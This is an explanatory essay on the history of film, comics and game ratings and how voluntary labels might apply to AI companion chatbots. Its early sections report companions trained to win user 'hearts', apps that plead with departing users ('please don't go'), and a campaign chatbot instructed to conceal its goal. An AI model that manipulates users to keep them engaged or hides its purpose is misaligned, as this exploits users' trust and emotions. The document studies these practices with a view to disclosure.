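# What film, comics and game ratings teach about voluntary labels for AI companions

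## Media ratings, AI companions and what a label would disclose

Media ratings are the seals, age categories and short warnings that film, comics and game companies attach to their products to tell buyers, especially parents, something about the contents beforehand. In the United States, these schemes are a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. The industries adopted each scheme while lawmakers were threatening to act. Hollywood studios adopted a list of content rules in 1930 and replaced it with age ratings in 1968, comics publishers adopted a code in 1954, and game companies founded a rating board in 1994.

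AI companions are a much newer product than films, comics or games. An AI companion is a chatbot built around a character and a continuing relationship with the user. People talk to it as a friend, partner or mentor, often for months, whereas they might ask an ordinary assistant for a recipe and leave. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count of 337 revenue-earning companion apps in mid-2025, with a combined total of roughly 220 million downloads. California and New York have passed laws on such products, and ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, has published a proposal for voluntary AI ratings modeled on film ratings. Whether that would work depends on which part of the film system it copies and what a label could disclose about a companion.

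### Three designs and one film

Three designs recur in the history of ratings. An approval code is a list of content rules that a work must meet to carry an industry seal. An age rating classifies a product by the ages it suits, without requiring changes to it. A descriptor is a short phrase, shown beside an age rating, that names a kind of content or a feature.

In a hypothetical thriller, a deckhand smuggles morphine on a night ferry. He has an affair with the captain's wife, shoots the captain in a bloody close-up, and sails off with the widow and the money. One character briefly takes the drug on screen, and another uses the strongest swear word once.

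Hollywood's approval code would have barred this film. The website *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* reproduces successive versions of the rules. In the 1930s they banned showing the illegal drug trade, detailed accounts of smuggling methods, brutal killings in detail, and adultery that looked attractive or justified. Films could never put the audience's sympathy on the side of crime. To get approval, the studio would have to change the cargo to diamonds, keep the captain's death out of frame, make the affair bring misery and have the police waiting on the dock. The audience would see a seal and learn nothing else about the contents, since the rules would already have removed most of what a parent might want to know about.

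Under the age ratings that replaced the Code, the studio can release the film as shot. A board of parents watches it and picks one of five categories: G for all ages, PG for parental guidance, PG-13 as a stronger caution for children under 13, R for films that under-17s may see only with a parent or guardian, and NC-17 for films that admit nobody aged 17 or under. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) set PG-13 as the minimum for any drug use, or for a single use of one of the harsher sexual swear words as an expletive. The association's *Ratings Guide* generally places bloody violence at R, so the shooting keeps out under-17s who come without a parent or guardian. The rules do not require cuts, but a studio that wants a larger audience can trim the blood and resubmit the film, and the board may view several versions before it certifies one. Age ratings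 can therefore also change films, through their effect on ticket sales.

The descriptor is the line in the box next to the letter. Under the association's rules, it covers only the content strong enough to earn the category, so an R film may also contain drugs and swearing at the PG-13 level that the box leaves out. The ferry film's descriptor might read "bloody violence", with no mention of the morphine, and a parent could easily mistake that for a full list.

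Game ratings needed to cover more than film ratings, because a game can do things to its player that a film cannot do to its viewer. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates games in the United States, adds "interactive elements" to its age categories and content descriptors. These are notices that a game shares the user's location, sells items during play, lets users interact or opens unrestricted internet access. They are a closer precedent for AI companions than film descriptors are, because they describe what a product does rather than what it depicts.

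### How a companion gets its character

An AI persona is the character an AI system presents, including its name, manner, role and stated relation to the user. Developers assemble it from several layers, so no single file contains it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) give an unusually complete list of the parts of one companion, Lita, which they built and ran for about a month in the office chat of nine colleagues in Japan.

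An AI companion is built on a general language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce plausible replies. Lita was built on Qwen3-Next, which its publisher makes available to anyone, and the researchers used it without further training. The same model could also answer questions about train times.

Many companies do train further, by rewarding some replies over others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI. Users can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a second model, on a million examples, to predict which replies would earn a heart. They then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on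 hearts drew 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward, and its tone became more "positive and bubbly". The helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat as the weight on hearts rose. When the researchers pushed the training too far, it produced a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!". They chose hearts partly for commercial reasons, since people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

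The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the software gives the model along with the user's messages. Lita's prompt called for a child of upper-primary-school age who spoke casually, kept to one or two sentences and avoided poetic language. On Character.AI, a large platform for such characters, users write much of this material for one another. The company's guide, *character book*, lists four influences on a reply: the attributes the creator sets, training from conversations (star ratings, for example), the user's self-description and the conversation so far.

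Lita's software kept the last twenty turns of a chat, up to a hundred facts about each user, a set of guesses about the user's habits, and up to fifty first-person notes on what Lita had supposedly noticed about itself. Before each reply, it looked up the guesses and notes with the highest confidence scores and pasted them into the model's input, which the user experienced as being remembered.

The last layer is the features of the app around the model. Lita could open a conversation on its own. Every three minutes, a loop drafted a message for each user. A second call to the model then decided whether to send it, with the instruction "when in doubt, false". Commercial apps go much further. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) walked through five popular companion apps in November 2025 and found that all of them nudged users to return regularly. Three paid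 a daily reward in the app's own currency, and three tracked the relationship in levels that unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". When the testers wrote that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, the character on one of them, Nomi, answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

A user who reads that message cannot tell where it came from. Someone may have written an instruction to plead with departing customers, training may have rewarded replies that kept people talking, or the model may have reproduced what a clingy friend says in the fiction it learned from. Users cannot see the training rewards, and they usually cannot see the company's instructions in the system prompt or the rules that decide what to store and when to send a message. Outside researchers have to work backwards from the replies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026)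 took real transcripts from three platforms, including Character.AI and Replika, and estimated what reward would best explain the chatbots' replies. Such an estimate describes how a system behaves but cannot establish what the company wanted.

Even letting users see inside the software may not be enough. Lita's users could list everything it currently held on them, but they could not see what it had discarded. Two of its three long-term memory layers were meant to strengthen an entry whenever a similar observation came in. Neither ever did, because the similarity test split text at spaces and the Japanese entries had none. The store of guesses about users had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Participants still rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, though nine colleagues of the developers are too few to show how users in general judge such things.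 The trial does show that developers can miss such a fault themselves. Ikeda and Ishikawa found it only months later, when they audited the code. If they had written a label in the spring saying that Lita built up a picture of each user over time, it would have been wrong even though they believed it.

### What the system is and what it is for

Identity disclosures are easy to confuse with purpose disclosures. An identity disclosure is a notice that the user is talking to an AI. A purpose disclosure is a notice of what the makers have built or instructed the AI to do to or for the user.

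In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) treat being an AI as a fact about the system, and being a tutor or a girlfriend as a role it can perform. A chatbot asked "Are you a human?" should therefore answer plainly that it is an AI. If asked "Are you my girlfriend?", it may answer yes, since an AI can play that role. The distinction is sensible and leaves room for role-play that the user has chosen. However, someone can know both the system's identity and its role without knowing the company's aims.

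In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) distinguish what a system is from what it is meant to do. They used a chatbot that argued for a political campaign. Some participants saw a card labelling the chat as AI-generated. Others saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions quoted on it, which gave the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and an order not to reveal its goal.

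For a companion, the identity disclosure would be something like "You are talking to an AI." A purpose disclosure might read, "This app messages you when you have been away, and we train it on the replies that users mark with a heart." The second is much harder to write. The campaign chatbot had one aim, which was written in its prompt, so the researchers could quote it. A companion's purpose may be spread over a training reward, a persona, a notification schedule and a subscription page, and someone, most obviously the company, has to put these together in a sentence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a purpose disclosure depends on what the deployer reports and can mislead, which is why they want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

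### What "voluntary" can mean

Nearly every scheme in this history is called "voluntary", a word that covers at least three situations. A company may label its product because it wants to, and would lose little by declining. It may label the product because it expects a law if it doesn't. Or it may have no practical way to sell the product without a label, because theatres, wholesalers, shops or app stores can refuse to carry unrated products.

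*The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* reproduces the Code's foreword from the 1940s, which declared that the work proceeded on a "purely voluntary basis" and that no one was compelled to follow the rules. The foreword also reported that every major company and 99% of the others took part, and it contrasted industry self-government with "economic regimentation or political dictatorship". For some years the Code also listed words that government censors always cut, including "Stick 'em up" in the United States and Canada, so studios that followed the list were obeying the censors in advance.

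Today's ratings mix the three meanings. A small independent producer may legally release a film unrated, but members of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, must submit every film they make or distribute for American theatres. The film board's *Frequently asked questions* call the ratings voluntary, describe them as an alternative to government censorship, and add that most theatres prefer to show rated films. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* also call the games system voluntary, but say that all console makers and some shops and online stores require a rating. A publisher who wants to release a game on a console therefore has, in effect, no choice. In such statements, "voluntary" means that the law does not require a rating, which can be true even when the market makes one unavoidable.

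### A finished film and an unfinished companion

The film rating system depends on a film staying the same after it is rated, so that every audience sees what the board saw. The board rates only completed films and watches each one in full. The rating applies only to that version, and the board may keep a copy to check that theatres are showing it.

Games are already hard to review in full before release. ESRB raters do not play a game through before rating it, partly because some games run past fifty hours and partly because each player takes a different path. They rely on what the publisher discloses, test many games after release, and can change a rating when an update adds content that goes beyond it.

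An AI companion has no complete version for a rater to watch, because its replies depend on what a particular user has said, what the software has stored about that user, and how the user has set up the character. The company can also replace the model or rewrite the instructions overnight. On Character.AI, the ratings that users give slowly shift a character's replies, so the character can change even when no one has released an update. The number of characters is another obstacle, which Rijo puts at more than eighteen million on that platform alone. Rauh and colleagues describe their own careful examination of five apps as a snapshot, and note that a short walk-through cannot catch behaviour that emerges over longer use. A rater could focus on the parts that stay the same across users for a while, such as the training reward, the standing instructions, the memory rules and the notification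 schedule, which users cannot see.

### Four questions for any scheme

Anyone judging a rating system, old or proposed, needs to find out, among other things, whether it prevents legislation and who enforces it. Its effect on legislation is hard to establish because a law may fail for reasons unrelated to the industry's promises, and a court may strike down a law that passes. As for enforcement, the body that writes the rules often has little power over companies outside its membership, and the effective penalties may come from a theatre chain or a shop.

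Rating bodies usually depend on fees from the companies whose products they rate, as the film board does, and established firms tend to help shape the rules. This risks capture, where a rating body serves those who fund or run it at the expense of the public or of rivals. People can also misunderstand a label even when they see it and trust it. For example, a parent who reads "bloody violence" beside the R may wrongly conclude that the ferry film has no drugs in it.

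## Film: from the Production Code to age ratings

Hollywood ran an approval code for more than thirty years and has run age ratings for nearly sixty, with many of the same studios in charge throughout. Few industries have tried both systems. Film also offers some of the best evidence on whether large companies capture a ratings system, because outside researchers have compared the ratings that large and small distributors get for similar content.

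### Censors in a hundred cities

American cities and states censored films before the industry had its own scheme. Chicago set up the first local censorship board, run by the police, in 1907. Pennsylvania created the first state board in 1911. By 1926 seven states and more than a hundred cities had followed, according to *G Is for Golden* (2018), a history published by the MPAA, the studios' trade association, for the fiftieth anniversary of its ratings.

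The boards had little in common. Pennsylvania's board objected to any mention of pregnancy, arguing that thousands of children in the audience believed that storks brought babies. New York's cut a scene in which a chimpanzee got a clean diaper. Boston's had special rules for Sundays. The Chicago police banned an educational film about the turkey trot and the tango because it might lead young people to dance halls, where there might be liquor.

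This was a commercial problem for the studios. A film that passed in Ohio could still need cuts in Kansas, so several edited versions had to circulate at once. Studios could not claim free speech protection, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films were a business and did not qualify for it. By the early 1920s there was also talk of federal censorship.

In 1922 the studio heads formed a trade association, now called the Motion Picture Association, and hired William Hays, an official in President Harding's administration, to run it. In 1927 Hays published a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" for producers, and in 1930 the association expanded it into the Production Code. Producers often ignored the Code for the next four years.

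### A seal, a fine and a boycott

The Code gained real force in 1934, partly because of the Catholic Church. That year John McNicholas, the Archbishop of Cincinnati, founded the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid films that offended Christian morality. The United States had about twenty million Catholics, and some Protestant groups supported the campaign. The Legion could reduce a film's audience across the country, whereas a state board could only keep it out of one state.

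That same year, the association opened an enforcement office, the Production Code Administration. Hays, who had promised that the industry would find a way "to put bad boys in their places", chose Joseph Breen, a Catholic layman, to run it. Member studios now needed a certificate from Breen before releasing a film, and risked a $25,000 fine for releasing one without it.

The fine was probably a weaker means of enforcement than the studios' control of theatres. The largest studios owned theatre chains, including most of the first-run theatres in the big cities, where films earned much of their money. Those theatres would not show a film without a seal. An independent producer who had never joined the association could reject Breen's terms, but then had few good screens left to sell to. The theatres acted as gatekeepers, businesses that can refuse to carry an unapproved product. Because the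 studios owned them, the studios' private rules could bind their competitors too.

Breen's office used this power on much more than sex and swearing. An early version of the Code banned films from depicting relationships between black and white characters. Another rule protected foreign countries from offence, which also suited companies that sold films abroad. Breen used it to stop several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War, including an adaptation of the novel *It Can't Happen Here*. The public had no way of knowing which films had been stopped.

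Filmmakers who wanted a seal bargained or looked for gaps in the Code. The makers of *Gone with the Wind* fought to keep the word "damn" in its most famous line, and reportedly shot a childbirth scene in shadow because the Code discouraged showing the mother's pain. Because kisses were limited to three seconds, Alfred Hitchcock had Cary Grant and Ingrid Bergman alternate kisses and dialogue for more than two minutes in *Notorious*.

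### How the seal lost its force

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case, and they had to start selling their theatre chains. Theatre owners could now book what they liked, including foreign films made without the Code in mind. They also had a reason to take risks, because television was taking their regular audience. In 1952 the Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to films, which weakened the government censorship boards whose interference the Code was meant to prevent.

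The director Otto Preminger tested the new situation in 1953 with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy whose characters talk about virginity and seduction. Breen's office refused it a seal and the Legion condemned it, but United Artists released it anyway and it made money. *Some Like It Hot*, with its gangsters, gambling and cross-dressing, broke several of the Code's restrictions and became one of the biggest hits of 1959. Producers could see that breaking the rules no longer kept audiences away.

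The association relaxed the Code in 1956. It lifted the prohibitions on interracial relationships, prostitution and drug use, but added guidelines against blasphemy and mockery of the clergy. Officials still had to approve scripts line by line. In 1966 Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Johnson, took over the association and had a heated negotiation over whether *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* could include the word "screw". The two sides settled on "hump the hostess". The same year MGM, a member of the association, failed to get approval for *Blowup* and released it through a subsidiary. Valenti then concluded that the Code no longer worked.

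### Why the industry switched

An approval code has to suit everyone in the audience, so a film for adults can pass only if it is also fit for children. As films became franker, the association could either keep refusing seals to successful films or loosen the rules until they were useless to parents. Ratings avoided this choice by letting a studio release *Virginia Woolf* to adults and tell politicians that theatres were keeping children away from it.

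The threat from lawmakers had also returned. In a 2018 interview with the MPAA, John Fithian, then head of the National Association of Theatre Owners, recalled that local governments across the country were setting up new boards in the 1960s. Theatre owners feared penalties, and studios feared that differing local standards would prevent them from releasing one version nationally. In 1969 Valenti told a newspaper association that the only alternative he could see to his system was censorship or classification by law.

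Valenti consulted studio heads, unions, politicians and religious groups before launching the ratings in November 1968. He most needed the theatre owners' agreement, because the studios could no longer give theatres orders. Joan Graves, who later chaired the rating board, has said the system might not exist if the owners had not promised to enforce it. The owners had their own reasons to do so, since theatre staff have to face angry parents.

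The original categories were G for general audiences, M for mature, R for restricted and X for adults only. M confused people, so the association changed it to GP in 1970 and to PG in 1972. The gap between PG and R became a problem in 1984, when *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* received a PG despite a scene in which a man's heart is torn from his chest. Its director, Steven Spielberg, raised the matter with Valenti, and the association added PG-13 that year. In 1990 it replaced X with NC-17 and introduced descriptors, at first only for films rated R. The theatre owners had pressed for descriptors because parents kept asking staff why a film had received its rating.

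### From submission to certificate

The association's Classification and Rating Administration, known as CARA, runs the system. Its rating board has eight to thirteen members, all parents with no other connection to the entertainment industry. Ordinary raters must have a child aged five to fifteen when they join. They can serve for up to seven years, but must leave once all their children have reached twenty-one. In 2018 the raters included a chiropractor, a special education assistant and a former telephone company representative. They came from several states, but all lived in Los Angeles while they served.

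A producer or distributor submits the finished film and pays a fee, which rises with the film's cost and the company's income. The raters watch the film together, and each fills in a ballot before any discussion. Each rater judges how most American parents would rate the film, even if the rater would choose a different rating. The raters then discuss the film, agree on a rating, and record on a second ballot what content made that rating necessary. A senior rater or the chair works with the others to write the descriptor from those second ballots.

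The company can accept the rating, or edit the film and resubmit it without paying again. A company outside the Motion Picture Association can also reject the rating. Under the association's rules, the chair may space out repeat screenings of a film in case the raters become less sensitive to it. This is a sensible precaution, and it shows that a film can go back to the raters repeatedly.

Distributors soon began re-editing films to get the ratings they wanted. Stephen Farber, a former intern at the board, found that they had done this to almost a third of the films produced in 1969. Many directors have no real choice about such cuts, because their contracts oblige them to deliver a film at a particular rating. Filmmakers are formally free to include whatever they like, as the association insists, but the pressure to cut now comes from the distributor's sales plans rather than from Breen,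 as it did under the Code.

A company that still objects can appeal, though only for the next less restrictive category. The appeals board consists mainly of people from studios and theatre companies, with fewer seats for independents and for outsiders who know about parents' standards. They watch the film and hear up to fifteen minutes from each side, followed by replies. Neither side may mention how the rating would affect the film's earnings or how other countries classified it. The members then vote in secret, and two-thirds of them must find the rating "clearly erroneous" to change it. In October 2022 the board split evenly on the horror film *Infinity Pool*, so its NC-17 stood (CARA, 2025). In 2023 the board overturned the R for Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City*, according to CARA.

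### Enforcement without a law

Most theatres follow the ratings, though no law requires it, because their owners agreed to in 1968 and because rated films bring fewer complaints. How strictly they enforce them has varied with political pressure. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, some in Congress proposed writing the ratings into law, with penalties for theatres that ignored them. In response, theatre owners announced with President Clinton that staff would ask young people for photo identification at R-rated films. The following year, the Federal Trade Commission began using test purchases to check whether they did.

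Online ticket sales have made age ratings harder to enforce because no clerk sees the buyer. Sellers post the age policy at checkout, and the person who takes the ticket at the door has to check ages.

The association controls advertising more directly, because a film can keep its rating only if its advertising is approved. A separate team reviews trailers, posters, television spots and online material for every rated film. MPAA reported that the team handled more than 68,000 items in a year, with eight people who promised an answer within 24 hours. If each item went to one reviewer, that would be about 34 items per person per working day. The team also decides which trailers may run before which films. A trailer for an R-rated film cannot run before a G or PG film, and may run before a PG-13 film only if the PG-13 film draws an older audience. The team considers more than the rating, because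 films as different as *Harry Potter* and *The Last Exorcism* both had a PG-13.

A distributor that breaks the rules can lose the film's rating and must then withdraw every rated copy from theatres. The association and the theatre owners can also delay the distributor's other films or suspend it from the rating system for up to ninety days. These penalties are serious for a company with a release date and a booked theatre chain, but would matter much less to someone who could reach the audience without theatres.

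### X, NC-17 and the cost of the adult label

The X rating was respectable at first. The X-rated *Midnight Cowboy* won three Academy Awards, and *A Clockwork Orange*, also rated X, was nominated. But the association had not registered X as a trademark, so anyone could apply it to a film without submitting the film for review. Pornographers did, and the public came to associate X with pornography, so serious films rated X looked pornographic too.

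When the association introduced NC-17 in 1990, it kept control of the name. All five current ratings are registered certification marks, and using one without permission counts as trademark infringement. That control extends beyond film. In March 2026, Meta agreed to limit its references to PG-13 when describing Instagram's accounts for teenagers.

Ownership protected NC-17 from imitators but did not remove the stigma. The Motion Picture Association's rules state that NC-17 does not mean "obscene" or "pornographic" and is not a negative judgment, but broadcasters and theatres make their own decisions. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reported that television advertisements for NC-17 films generally could not run before 10 p.m., that print advertising was harder to place, and that some theatres were reluctant to show the films.

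By September 2018 the board had given an X or NC-17 to 524 of 29,791 films, or fewer than one in fifty. More than half of all films had an R. Some of that gap must reflect what filmmakers wanted to shoot, but some filmmakers also cut their films to get an R. Others gave up the rating and released their films unrated, and the totals leave those films out. The number of X and NC-17 ratings is therefore a poor measure of how many films contain material that parents would want kept from children.

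### Who controls the board

The studios and theatre owners influence every part of the rating system except the individual vote. The head of the studios' association appoints the chair of the rating board with the agreement of the theatre owners' president. The leaders of the two associations decide penalties and can revise the rules. A company that wants to take a dispute further must go to mediation and then to binding private arbitration.

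The main protection against studio influence is that studios take no part in deciding individual ratings and the raters come from outside the industry. But ordinary raters serve at the chair's discretion, and the industry's leaders choose the chair. Studios may therefore be able to influence ratings through the chair, though this is not evidence that they have done so.

Appointing experts to the board could make it more lenient rather than stricter. *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (2012), which examined how local rating systems differ, found that boards with experts in paediatrics, psychology or sociology tended to be more lenient than boards made up only of parents or laypeople.

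Secrecy makes the charge of capture hard to test. The association withholds the names of ordinary raters so that filmmakers and campaigners cannot lobby them, which is reasonable. It also keeps their ballots confidential, excludes the press from appeals, forbids any recording and declines to discuss how the board reached a particular rating. The MPAA concedes that this last policy can allow inaccurate reports to spread. In CARA's 2010 brochure *The Movie Rating System*, the head of the board introduced the subject with a newspaper cartoon about a man deep in the association's building who alone understood what was appropriate for children under thirteen.

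Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* attacked the board's methods in 2006. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, recounts the experience of Matt Stone, a creator of *South Park* who was interviewed in the film. Stone said that when his early independent film *Orgazmo* received an NC-17, the board would not explain what he had to change. When the *South Park* film, backed by Paramount, received the same rating, the board told him exactly what to cut. This is one filmmaker's account of two cases, but it describes an advantage for studio-backed films that would not show in their final ratings. In 2007 the association named its senior raters and assigned them to talk to filmmakers. They now also advise on scripts before shooting. Any submitter can consult them, so the change should have narrowed the gap Stone described, but the association has published nothing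 that would let an outsider measure it.

### Sex and violence

Critics have long complained that the board treats sex more harshly than violence. In 1999 Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman pointed out that sexually explicit films received an NC-17 while few if any films with comparably graphic violence did. The association denies favouring either and says the board considers everything in context.

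The written rules are more exact about sex and language than about violence. A second use of a harsh sexual swear word requires an R, as does a single use in a sexual sense, unless two-thirds of the raters vote for an exception. Sexually oriented nudity generally rules out a PG-13. The rules set no numerical limit on violence, but a PG-13 film generally may not contain violence that is "both realistic and extreme or persistent". A film with a long gunfight can therefore avoid an R if the fight shows little blood or is fought with ray guns.

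Rating sex more harshly than violence suits studios that sell action films to teenagers, but it also matches what parents tell the association. In its 2018 survey, 79% of parents were very or extremely concerned about graphic sex scenes and 60% about graphic violence. A board with no ties to the studios would probably also rate sex more harshly if it followed its instructions and reflected majority opinion, so the pattern is weak evidence that the studios have captured the board.

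A better objection is to the instructions. *Applying social science research to film ratings* argues that the system relies on estimates of what offends parents, and that its assumptions conflict with research on how media affect young viewers. The paper proposes rating films by what harms children instead. The two standards can differ widely. A companion app that sends a lonely child affectionate messages every evening might offend no one, and a board that looked for offence would pass it.

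### Independents and the major studios

Counting R ratings can't show whether the board favours big studios, because independents may make films with stronger content. David Waguespack of the University of Maryland and Olav Sorenson of Yale therefore needed a measure of content that did not come from the board. They used Kids-in-Mind, a website that describes the content of films in detail for parents and gives each film numerical scores. Their study, *The Ratings Game*, published in *Organization Science* in 2011, covered 2,404 films.

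Among films with the same level of content, those from the association's members received more lenient ratings than those from independent distributors, and films with well-connected producers and directors were also rated more leniently. A big-studio film on the border between PG-13 and R was 26% less likely to get the R, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*. In the University of Maryland's *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), Sorenson gave the example of a film with moderate sex and violence, scoring 12 on the site's scale, which "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent distributed it. The two figures come from different comparisons, and the second is an example at one point on the scale, so neither should be taken as the general size of the bias.

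Waguespack and Sorenson suggested three explanations. Powerful studios might influence the board, a strong reputation might make raters see a film more favourably, or raters might expect film-makers to keep producing the kind of work they are known for. Directors with a history of R-rated films received stricter ratings than others for the same content, which supports the third explanation. Pressure from studios would not easily explain this.

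There may also be a more innocent cause. Large studios submit films constantly and know which shots tend to trigger an R. They could cut those shots without changing a film's overall score much. The website's scores are also judgments, and two films with the same total can differ in tone. Sorenson's own example is a poor illustration of an independent losing out to a major. He considered *Lost in Translation*, which received an R, no more risqué than Warner Brothers' *Must Love Dogs*, which received a PG-13. But Focus Features, which distributed *Lost in Translation*, belonged to Universal.

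The average across 2,404 films is much stronger evidence than any pair of films. It supports the conclusion that independents were at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratings would also have misled a parent comparing two films, since a major studio's film could have stronger content than an independent film with the same rating.

The financial cost to independents is less certain. Films rated PG or PG-13 in the sample earned 76% more than R-rated films, but the two groups also differ in budget, genre and marketing. *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* linked restrictive ratings to weaker opening weekends but found no significant effect on total takings. The opening weekend may still matter a great deal to a small distributor that has to persuade theatres to keep its film for a second week.

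The association answers its critics by citing the record of appeals. Companies appealed 428 of the 29,791 ratings issued up to September 2018, or 1.4%, and won 165 times. In 2017 they appealed five of 563 ratings and won once. CARA (2017) said there were usually fewer than a dozen appeals a year, but it put the annual total of films at 800 to 900, well above the association's own count for 2017.

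The small number of appeals could mean that most companies think their ratings are fair, or that cutting a scene is cheaper and more certain than persuading two-thirds of an industry panel, especially close to a release date. Companies that did appeal won almost 39% of the time. That is a high rate if a rating must be clearly wrong to be overturned, but companies presumably appeal only their better cases. The published totals do not separate independents from major studios, so they cannot be used to test Waguespack and Sorenson's argument.

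### Gun violence and ratings creep

Ratings creep is a gradual loosening of what a rating allows. It would benefit studios, which could show stronger material to a larger audience, and mislead parents who remember what a rating used to mean. Most of the evidence concerns guns in PG-13 films.

Brad Bushman of Ohio State University and colleagues at the Annenberg Public Policy Center in Philadelphia published the first of these studies in 2013. They took half of the top thirty films of each year since 1950, divided them into five-minute segments and had trained coders look for violence. For films released since 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, the coders also recorded guns in the violent segments. HealthDay's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Has Tripled Since 1985* describes this design. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013)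 reported that by 2012 the top-selling PG-13 films contained more gun violence than the top-selling R-rated ones.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has given inconsistent figures for the rise in gun violence in PG-13 films. In 2013 it said the violence had more than tripled since 1985. Its later release, *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films*, described that finding as more than a doubling. The later release also announced an update that extended the count to 2015 and found that the trend had continued.

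For the update, Daniel Romer and colleagues counted the five-minute segments in which someone fired a weapon and hit another person. They included the blasters in *Star Wars* and counted each segment once, however many people were shot in it. In popular PG-13 films, the number of these segments rose from 1 an hour in 1985 to 2.63 in 2015, as Valley News reported. That is a rise from about one segment in twelve to more than one in five.

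These studies show that popular PG-13 films came to contain much more shooting, but not quite that the board lowered its standard. That would require evidence that it now gives a PG-13 to films it would once have rated R. The mix of films has also changed. HuffPost reported that Romer attributed the recent rise to superhero and comic-book films, which often get a PG-13 because they take place in fantasy worlds and leave out the blood and suffering that shooting causes. The board may have applied the same rule throughout while studios learned to make films that satisfied it.

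In either case, a parent who relies on the rating faces more gun violence. The association generally defends its ratings by saying that they should change with parents' values, and that the board reflects standards without setting them. Its surveys show broad satisfaction, with 83% of parents calling the ratings accurate in the one published by MPA (2026). But a parent can find the ratings accurate overall and still object to this much shooting in a PG-13 film.

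*Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2018) tested whether parents had grown used to gun violence, in which case the ratings board could claim to be following them. It found no emotional numbing. Parents were more willing to let children see shootings that seemed justified, but they still considered the films more suitable for children older than thirteen. The American system has no category between PG-13, which warns about children under thirteen, and R, which restricts everyone under seventeen, so neither rating matches the judgment of a parent who thinks a film is suitable from age fifteen.

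## The Comics Code and the distributors who enforced it

American comics publishers adopted two approval codes. The first, from the late 1940s, lapsed within a few years. The second, from October 1954, had many of the same rules but lasted until 2011. It was strong early on because wholesalers refused to carry most comics without its seal.

### A seal without reviewers

In 1948 an association of prosecutors called for laws against selling crime, sex and horror comics to children, and some towns passed them. Around that time publishers formed the Association of Comics Magazine Publishers. *Red Hot Thrill* (2013) dates its founding to May 1947 and gives it 35 members. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) dates it to July 1948 and gives it 12 major publishers, who produced about a third of all comics. The lower figure is more plausible, since the Senate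 report counted only 34 comics publishers in 1948.

The association's six-point code forbade scenes of sadistic torture, crime stories that invited sympathy or imitation, jokes about divorce, and drawings of women wearing less than an ordinary bathing suit. At first the association reviewed members' comics before publication, and those comics carried a seal.

Dell, the largest publisher, refused to join. Its vice president, Helen Meyer, later told senators that crime publishers would have used Dell as an "umbrella". Newsdealers had no time to read every comic, so a shared seal would have made a crime comic look as wholesome as a Dell comic. Other publishers left because they objected to their fellow members. The association's lawyer said that William Gaines of EC (Entertaining Comics) had resigned to avoid meeting the standards. In the *Testimony of William M. Gaines*, Gaines said he left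 mainly because his share of the costs would have been $2,000, but he admitted that one of his current magazines would have broken the code.

By 1950 the association could no longer afford to review comics and had stopped. The remaining members kept printing the seal, still telling parents that their comics conformed to the code. Senators later saw crime and horror comics that carried it.

### Wertham and the Senate hearings

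Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children, was the best-known critic of comics. He argued that children imitated what they read and grew used to violence, and he wanted to ban sales of comics to children. He campaigned for years without getting a law passed, then published *Seduction of the Innocent* in the spring of 1954.

Wertham told the Senate that comics affected children's behavior only in combination with other influences. He also said that Hitler was "a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". He left out contrary evidence. According to American Heritage's *Funny Business*, nearly 60% of the psychiatrists who answered a questionnaire he had designed for an earlier Senate inquiry saw no link between comics and delinquency. But in a Gallup poll in November 1954, 70% of respondents partly blamed comics for teenage crime.

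A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York on April 21 and 22 and June 4, 1954. It estimated that publishers were printing more than 30 million crime and horror comics a month, about a fifth of all comics. Gaines, who had started publishing horror in 1950, asked to testify. He said he tested stories on his friends' children by asking whether they had enjoyed them and guessed the ending, but had never tested whether the stories did harm. He said his only limit was good taste.

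Senator Estes Kefauver then held up a cover showing a man with a bloody axe and a woman's severed head. Gaines said it was in good taste for a horror comic. A cover in bad taste, he said, might show the head held higher, with blood dripping from the neck. The exchange made the front page of the *New York Times*.

Gaines had a stronger defense on race. Wertham had said that one of Gaines's comics taught race hatred because its characters used ethnic slurs, but the story, "The Whipping", condemned racism. Ash (2025), in *The Eye Is the Window for the Soul*, notes that the captions conveyed most of this message, so a reader who looked only at the dialogue could get the opposite impression. Gaines conceded that some of his readers had also missed the message.

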